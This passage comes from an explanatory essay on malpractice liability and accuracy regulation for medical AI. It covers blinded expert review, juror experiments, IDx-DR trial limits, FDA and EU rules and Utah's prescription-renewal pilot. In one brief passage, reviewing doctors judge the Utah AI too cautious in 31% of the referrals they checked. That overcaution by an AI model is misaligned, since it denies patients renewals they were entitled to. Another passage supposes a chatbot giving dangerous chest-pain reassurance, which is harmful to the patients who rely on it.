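2. An independent expert runs the scan through that version, repeatedly if the output can vary.
3. The expert also runs similar scans from other women, to see whether the error belongs to a pattern. For example, these might be scans of dense breasts from the same scanner.
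4. Someone else mixes the disputed scan with similar ones and gives them to radiologists who do not know the outcomes or what the software decided.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten radiologists each read 100 scans: the woman's, 19 others with cancer and 80 from healthy women. Eight would recall her for more tests. That is strong evidence of a visible abnormality if the same radiologists would recall only 10% of the healthy women, but weak evidence if they would recall 60%. This comparison is essential because radiologists who suspect they are reading for a lawsuit will be more alert than usual, and because a fifth of these scans show cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening.

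If only two of the ten would recall her, the woman has little chance of proving that a competent reader would have seen the tumour. She would need another basis for her claim, such as a known fault or an ignored warning about image quality. If eight would recall her, she still has to show that somebody's carelessness caused the miss, because a careful radiologist can overlook a tumour that most colleagues would find. But software that overlooks such a tumour may tend to miss others like it, and the similar scans can show whether ordinary testing would have revealed that weakness.

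Blinding can also help assess decisions that don't involve reading an image, such as a hospital's choice of threshold. A court could show independent specialists the hospital's threshold and the test results it had when choosing it, mixed with those from other hospitals. The specialists would say which choices they could defend, without knowing which hospital had been sued. Because no radiologist read this woman's scan, this might be more useful in her case than another reading of her mammogram.

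### What a rerun can prove

Software that scores mammograms usually gives the same image the same score every time. If a rerun produces a different score from the one in the hospital's log, the version, the settings or the image file has probably changed. If the scores match, further reruns add almost no evidence, because they only repeat the same program's result. Agreement among ten radiologists is stronger evidence because each of them reads the image separately.

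A language model's answers often vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot told a man his chest pain was harmless, and an expert repeats the whole conversation 200 times. One rerun gives the same dangerous reassurance. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Even if none of the reruns had gone wrong, the rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that the system never gave it.

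The rate matters for breach because it shows what testing would have found. If a fraction *r* of answers is dangerous and the developer tests *n* independent conversations, the chance that it sees at least one dangerous answer is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If the problem occurs in 0.5% of conversations, 100 test conversations have a 39% chance of revealing it, and 1,000 have a 99% chance. If a careful developer would have run 1,000 tests on chest pain, this developer should have known about the problem. The developer may have missed it by chance if 100 tests would have been enough to show reasonable care.

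Rerunning the system after the harm means little if the conditions have changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists factors that can alter the result, including the model version, the random seed (the number that starts the random choices), the documents the system retrieved, and updates by the provider. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) notes that a company can change the system it runs under a model's name, so the same name doesn't guarantee the same system. Investigators often can't access the model without the provider's cooperation.

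*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning a live model and reconstructing the original run from stored responses. A reconstruction can reliably show what the system did. If it includes the woman's score, a court can also work out whether a lower threshold would have flagged her. But a reconstruction cannot show how a corrected version of the system would have scored her scan, because that requires a working model.

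If the developer has withdrawn the old version and kept no copy, an expert may have only its successor to test. If the successor flags the tumour, the image contained enough information for the newer system to find it, but a careful developer might not have been able to build that system in time to help this woman. If the successor misses the tumour, that suggests the case was hard, but both versions may share the same fault. Blinded radiologists can still read the image, so some evidence remains even without the original software.

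### How mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI

An AI system can also provide hindsight when it catches something that a radiologist misses. In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how potential jurors respond to this. They gave 652 adults a case about a missed brain bleed and 682 others a case about a missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

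| What the jurors were told about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It caught the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It caught it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, an AI system that had caught the bleed clearly hurt the radiologist's defense compared with no AI. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed that disadvantage. Disclosing the error rates made much less difference in the cancer case, and with about 136 people in each group, those smaller changes could be due to chance.

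Michael Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that telling them its error rates corrects the assumption. The jurors may also have been reasoning sensibly. If half of a system's alarms are false, a careful radiologist has more reason to disagree with one. If the system is nearly always right when it reports nothing abnormal, but it still missed the bleed, the bleed may have been hard to see.

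But the 1% figure can mislead, because when a condition is rare, even a system that clears everybody has a low false omission rate. Jurors should therefore also hear what share of bleeds the system misses.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the Brown team's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that AI had correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist had found no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, before and after seeing the result. After one reading, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) found a breach, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) after two.

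The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* notes that the benefit might come from giving an opinion before seeing the AI's result, rather than from the second reading. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the radiologist who read twice did both. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

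These results give radiologists a reason to follow the software even when they think it is wrong. Baird warns that patients would then face unnecessary scans and anxiety. A court can reduce that pressure on radiologists by telling jurors how often the system raises false alarms, and by asking blinded radiologists whether they would have overruled the alarm in this case.

### Juries and court-appointed experts

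An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), looked at treatment advice. It recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read about a doctor whose AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

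In many countries, though, court-appointed experts have more influence on malpractice cases than juries do. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German judges usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher number means a more reasonable decision. (The paper prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, which must mean 6.07.)

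| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI advice, in either kind of legal system.

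The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice persisted in the repeat study but fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71. The tests counted ratings as "equivalent" if they differed by up to half a standard deviation, which is about 0.7 points among the German doctors. Those doctors' ratings are also consistent with a simpler preference for accepting the AI's advice, whatever it was. They worked at four university hospitals, and a specialist who regularly advises courts might judge differently. Court experts also examine the patient's records, whereas these doctors read a short scenario about one type of cancer.

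### Why the results do not transfer to developers

In all of these experiments, participants judged a doctor who could accept or overrule the software. In the mammogram case, no doctor saw the scan, and the woman is suing the organisations that removed the doctor's review. Participants in the experiments did not judge whether a threshold was reasonable or whether a developer had tested enough.

Evidence that helps a doctor may hurt a developer. A high rate of false alarms gives a radiologist a reason to doubt the software, but it could also be evidence that the developer knew its product was unreliable. Jurors might also expect more of machines than of people. In interviews for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography in Sweden*, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. Interviews with a small group cannot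 show how a jury would vote, but they are a reason not to assume that jurors would be as sympathetic to developers as to doctors.

One recent experiment, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did include the firms that deploy AI. In it, 199 American adults each judged two of four imagined cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave some of the fault to the AI itself.

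The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Part of this happened because the remaining shares had to grow to total 100%. After allowing for proportional growth, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

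This could cost an injured person money, since many courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. The woman in the mammogram case did nothing wrong, so jurors have little reason to blame her. They could more easily blame someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice despite a warning. A judge could explain at the start that only people and organisations can be at fault, although the experiment did not test whether an early explanation helps.

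The experiments also leave out expert witnesses for both sides and discussion among jurors. Because every participant in the medical studies knew the patient was harmed, those studies cannot show how much hindsight affected the verdicts. An experiment on developers would need to describe the same testing and threshold to two groups, and tell only one of them about the woman's cancer.

### Whether better care would have changed the outcome

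Even if the woman proves a breach, she must still show that careful conduct would probably have led to an earlier diagnosis and that the earlier diagnosis would have helped her.

If she complains that the software should have referred her scan, the question is what a radiologist would have done with it. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists had caught 141 (63%) of the 223 cancers that the software would have ruled out. A court that knew only that a woman was one of those 223 could find that a radiologist would probably have caught her cancer. Blinded review gives better evidence about a particular scan. If eight out of ten radiologists recall her, that supports her claim, but if only two do, that suggests a referral would have made no difference. If she complains that the developer should have corrected a fault, the best evidence comes from rerunning her scan on the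 corrected version.

Proving that an error changed the patient's outcome can be harder. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless. The resulting delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. An English patient in that position can still claim for other harm the delay caused, such as more severe treatment.

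Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award to the family of a man whose doctor had failed to diagnose his stomach cancer. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000 and put the lost chance of survival at 37.5%, so the family received $328,125 for the lost chance. Other states keep the all-or-nothing rule.

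That rule works especially badly for software, because one fault can affect many patients in the same way. Suppose a fault delays diagnosis for 100 women and reduces each woman's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The delay prevents 17 cures, but under the English rule none of the women can recover damages for it. If the fault instead reduces their chances from 60% to 43%, it again prevents 17 cures, but all 57 uncured women could claim in full. Paying each uncured woman for the 17-point loss would bring the developer's total bill closer to the harm it caused in both cases.

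## Setting error limits in advance by regulation

A court examines a hospital's software only after a patient has been harmed. A regulator can decide beforehand how much error to accept and keep systems that exceed that limit off the market. A court hearing an injured patient's case then has less need to work out what miss rate was tolerable.

### What a limit has to specify

For the mammogram system, a rule with invented figures might have five parts:

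1. The system may clear scans only from women aged 50 to 70 without symptoms, and only from scanners on which the developer has tested it.
2. In a trial planned in advance, it must find at least 85% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy women (its specificity).
3. It must send every scan it cannot read to a radiologist.
4. Hospitals must report missed cancers to the developer, which must pass the totals to the regulator.
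5. If the total exceeds a stated number, radiologists must take over the affected scans until the developer finds the cause.

The rule needs both percentages because software that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and software that clears everybody has perfect specificity. At the hospital's three thresholds, the system found 80%, 90% and 95% of cancers and correctly cleared 97%, 95% and 90% of healthy women. The high threshold therefore fails, while the middle and low ones pass. The 85% is not arbitrary either, since the hospital's radiologists in the earlier example missed 9 cancers in 60. (Britain's law on self-driving cars names its comparator, careful and competent drivers, and leaves the numbers for later.)

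A limit on the false omission rate would not work as a substitute, because when a disease is rare, that rate is low even for software that reports that nobody has the disease.

### The diabetic eye test of 2018

The best-documented example of such a limit is the one for IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic employee photographs each eye twice, and the software decides whether the patient needs a specialist. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

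*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and excluded people who reported persistent vision loss or blurring. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider images, which expert readers graded without knowing the software's answer. An outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

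| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value the statistical test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | Below 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | Below 77.5% |

The 85% pass mark for sensitivity is less strict than it looks. The system passed by finding 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87%), but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the trial doesn't show that the true sensitivity is above the pass mark. To show that with the same measured sensitivity, the trial would have needed nearly 900 people with the disease. A regulator should say whether a limit applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of the interval, because the second is much harder to meet.

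Accepting a miss rate of up to 15% was still reasonable. Fewer than half of people with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many the realistic alternative was no test. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had found only 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease. The system also did better on the cases that were most dangerous to miss, flagging 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

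The design specified what to do when the software rejected the photographs. The operator could make up to three attempts, then dilate the pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. About 24% of participants needed the drops. In the end, the software gave an answer for 819 of 852 people (96.1%). Ten of the other 33 had the disease. A clinic that refers all 33 to a specialist will not miss those ten, but if it sends them home, the share of diseased patients it catches falls from 87% to 83%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both dropped when researchers counted patients with unreadable or missing photographs, so a limit should state how to count them.

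From laboratory results alone, the FDA would have overestimated the system's accuracy. An almost identical version had missed 3 cases in 100 on a laboratory dataset, compared with 13 in 100 in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, since the experts in the trial saw more of the retina than the software did.

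IDx also accepted liability for the system's performance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes this liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. This makes sense because a family doctor who uses the test usually cannot check its reading of a retina. But the arrangement doesn't guarantee compensation to everyone whose disease the system misses. The regulator expected some misses when it approved the system, and a patient would normally still have to prove negligence or a defect.

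The FDA cleared another autonomous eye test, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%. The review counts only IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) and EyeArt, but the FDA cleared a third test, AEYE-DS, in 2022. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the American Hospital Association puts the number of AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation at more than 1,240, but most of them assist a clinician. ChestLink, which has had approval in Europe since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, is more similar to the mammogram system.

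### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a developer tests its software on 300 scans with cancer and the software misses none. The true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the software misses a fraction *r* of cancers, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of no misses is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so a system that misses one cancer in 100 would pass this test about one time in 20. The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, or about 3/*n*. The last column shows how many women a trial would have to screen to include *n* cancers, at 60 cancers per 10,000 women.

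| Cancers tested, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 167,000 |

Only women with cancer provide evidence of how often a system misses cancers, so a system that missed none in a trial of 5,000 women might still miss nearly one in ten. Setting separate limits for different groups requires even larger trials. If a third of the cancers are in women with dense breasts, a trial needs 150,000 women to include 300 such cancers. Developers can save time by testing on stored scans with known outcomes, or by recruiting people at higher risk, as the IDx-DR trial did, but those cases may be easier or harder than the ones in ordinary screening.

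A poor system can also pass a small trial by luck. A system that really finds 80% of cancers has about a 19% chance of finding more than 85% in a trial with 50 cancers. With 198 cases, the number of diseased patients in the IDx-DR trial, the chance falls to about 3%.

### Monitoring and the trigger for withdrawal

One hospital sees too few missed cancers to notice a change quickly, so the regulator should pool the counts from many hospitals. If 100 hospitals each screen 10,000 women a year and the software misses six cancers per 10,000 women, the expected total is 50 misses a month. A sensible trigger would be a monthly total above 70, because chance alone would produce one in well under 1% of months, whereas a fault that doubled the misses would produce one almost every month.

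Missed cancers come to light months or years after the scan, so a second trigger should use something the hospital can count at once, such as the number of flagged scans. At the middle threshold, one hospital flags about 46 scans a month. If it installs new scanners and the number falls to 23, something has probably gone wrong, and the hospital can notice the drop in the first month.

Withdrawing the software would harm some patients if it usually misses fewer cancers than radiologists do. The first trigger should therefore send only the suspect scans to radiologists, such as those from one type of scanner, and a full withdrawal should wait for evidence of a general fault. Both steps assume that the hospital still has radiologists available, so a regulator that lets software work alone should require a plan for reading scans without it.

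### The American consultation of 2026

These methods suit software that takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, but a chatbot that advises patients can receive almost any question. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA warns in the paper that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The paper would not directly cover the mammogram system, which only scores images.

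The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a tool that estimates the risk of a future heart problem with one that tells a patient to go to an emergency department. For approval, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, safety and communication. The developer would then confirm the results with real patients' data, a prospective study, or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a clinic without affecting care.

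The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade is reasonable where errors are mild and show up quickly, but poor for a system like the hospital's, whose errors are serious and stay hidden for a year. The first patients would bear the uncertainty without knowing it.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a more basic gap in the paper, which discusses how to test these devices but not how a developer should choose the acceptance criteria. IDx-DR had a pass mark for each kind of error. Without a pass mark, a competency test would show the public how a chatbot performed, but not whether that was good enough. Lenz adds that the agency has previously offered to accept less certainty early on in exchange for later data, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

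The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the 19 October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants regulators to count both failing to send a patient for care and sending one needlessly. It also opposes abrupt category lines, because manufacturers may design products around them. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches, Bettelheim reports. Healthcare providers' associations, by contrast, want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

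The Chamber is right about specific tasks, since a chatbot could do well on average and still fail to recognise a stroke. Its complaint about abrupt lines is weaker, because every pass mark is an abrupt line. Nothing has changed yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor policy, and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

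### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI is meant to renew existing prescriptions on its own. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

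The prescription-renewal pilot has most of the parts of a good limit. It covers a defined task and a fixed list of drugs, and patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026). Fortune (2026) reported at the start that the plan was for doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each drug category, and then a random 10%.

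Neither check can rule out rare harm. Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If the AI later made ten serious errors while working alone, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing them all. Sampling riskier drugs more heavily would help.

Early results give reasons for caution. Doctronic had said that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and the figure rises to 97% when a second doctor's approvals are included. The AI declined the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the clinical referrals they reviewed. The reviewers were Doctronic's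 own doctors, but the state has started an independent review.

After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor authorising every renewal. The state's medical licensing board had called for its suspension in April. An earlier update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about the supervised system but is little evidence of how the AI would perform without doctors. Doctronic says it can "tune" the AI to approve more requests. Utah should treat any such change as a new threshold and require a new test.

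Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Insurance pays what the company legally owes, but it doesn't determine when the company is liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether such a company has the responsibility of a prescribing doctor. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the head of an industry coalition as saying Utah is considering shared liability.

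### Europe's accuracy requirement

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The Act sets no minimum level, but developers must declare their system's level of accuracy in the instructions. Article 9 requires them to test against measures and thresholds they have defined beforehand. For medical devices, these duties start in August 2028.

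Letting the developer propose its own limit allows flexibility, and one number could hardly suit both a mammogram reader and a system that sorts job applications. But a developer could declare 80% sensitivity, meet it, and argue that 80% was appropriate. The outside body that assesses a medical device can reject a weak target, and technical standards may eventually narrow the developer's choice. Until then, a court should ask why the developer picked its number, as it would under *Bolitho* anyway.

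### What compliance should do for a defendant

Suppose the mammogram system met every limit and still cleared the woman's scan. The law could give that fact four different effects.

| Effect of compliance | Example | What the woman could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum only | In *Penney*, the laboratory's expected miss rate did not excuse a careless reading | That a careful firm would have done more |
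| Evidence of care | The American restatement on product liability lets a court consider compliance with safety rules but does not make it decisive | The same, against stronger opposition |
| A presumption | Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it met the federal safety standards for the risk that caused the harm | That the standard was inadequate, or that the firm withheld information |
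| Full protection | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) bars most state claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review | Little, unless the firm broke the federal rules |

The last row covers few AI systems. Most reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that this lighter review generally does not bar patients' claims.

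Some legislators want to give developers more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027. The bill would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish specified documents about each model and its known failures. It requires disclosure but sets no accuracy limit, so a developer could be protected even if its system was bad, as long as it described the system honestly. The bill would probably not help the developer in the running case, because no professional used the software's answer on the woman's scan.

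State laws already in force are narrower. A 2025 Utah law gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence to some charges of practising therapy without a licence. To qualify, a supplier must have a written policy that includes testing whether the chatbot poses more risk than a licensed therapist would. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state separately agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. That promise doesn't by itself stop an injured patient from suing.

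From 1996, Michigan protected drug makers from nearly all claims over FDA-approved drugs. The legislature repealed that protection in 2023, and the repeal took effect in 2024.

A presumption is the best of the four options for AI, provided it covers only what the regulator examined. If the trial showed 90% sensitivity in women with dense breasts, the developer should not have to defend that rate again before every jury. But the presumption should not apply to a claim about these women if the trial never reported results for them. It also should not protect a developer that hid a fault, or a hospital that changed the threshold after the trial. Full protection leaves people harmed by tolerated errors to bear their own losses. A legislature that grants it should also set up a compensation fund, as Congress did for childhood vaccines in 1986.

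### Changing the limit

The IDx-DR trial tested a locked program, but developers now update software often. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what a developer may change and which tests the new version must pass. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the developer planned before the first assessment. If a device maker builds its software on another company's language model, that company may change the model independently, so the device maker should rerun its tests on a schedule as well as after its own updates.

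If a rule allows each update to be two percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, five updates can lower a system's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Every version should therefore also have to meet the original limit.

Repeated testing on the same cases can also let a system pass by luck. A version that finds 84% of cancers on average has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least 85% in a test with 300 cancers. If a developer tries ten such versions and their results vary independently, at least one will almost certainly pass. The regulator should keep some cases secret, limit the number of attempts, and replace the cases from time to time.

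Firms can plan around a limit that never changes, but it goes out of date. EyeArt reported 96% sensitivity two years after IDx-DR passed the 85% minimum required of it. The two trials are not directly comparable, but a test that missed 14% of cases would look much worse beside EyeArt than it would have in 2018.

Raising the minimum sensitivity to match the best system can also hurt patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have serious eye disease. An inexpensive test with 87% sensitivity that reaches 900 of the 1,000 finds about 78 cases. A test with 96% sensitivity that reaches only 500 finds 48. The regulator should raise the minimum once better systems are available to roughly as many patients, and should give existing products a deadline to meet it.

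The greater danger of a moving limit is that courts will apply a new limit to earlier scans. Suppose the hospital's software cleared the woman's scan in 2026, when the limit was 85%, and the regulator raised it to 92% in 2028. At a trial in 2029, the new limit would make the developer look careless. The regulator should publish each limit with its starting date and review it at fixed intervals, perhaps every three years. Courts should use the limit in force on the day of the scan. The older limit would still not excuse a developer that had a free correction in 2026 and failed to send it out.
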